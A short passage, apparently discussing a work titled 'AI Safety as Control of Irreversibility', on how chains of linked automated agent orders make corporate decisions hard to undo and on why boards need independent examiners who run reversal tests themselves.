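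*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* predicts that decisions become harder to undo as automated actions become more numerous and more closely linked, even if the error rate stays the same. If a carmaker's agent orders 10,000 seats, its suppliers' agents may order foam, steel and lorries within minutes. Cancelling the seats an hour later would then mean reversing all those orders too. A board could measure how hard its decisions are to undo by reversing a minor policy once a year and recording how long the reversal takes, what it costs and whether it lasts.

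Nearly all of this evidence is in the company's own records, so shareholders and employees would need somebody independent to examine it, much as auditors examine the accounts. The examiners should run some of the tests themselves, because if they only ask the company's AI to summarise its own logs, they will depend on the system they are supposed to check.
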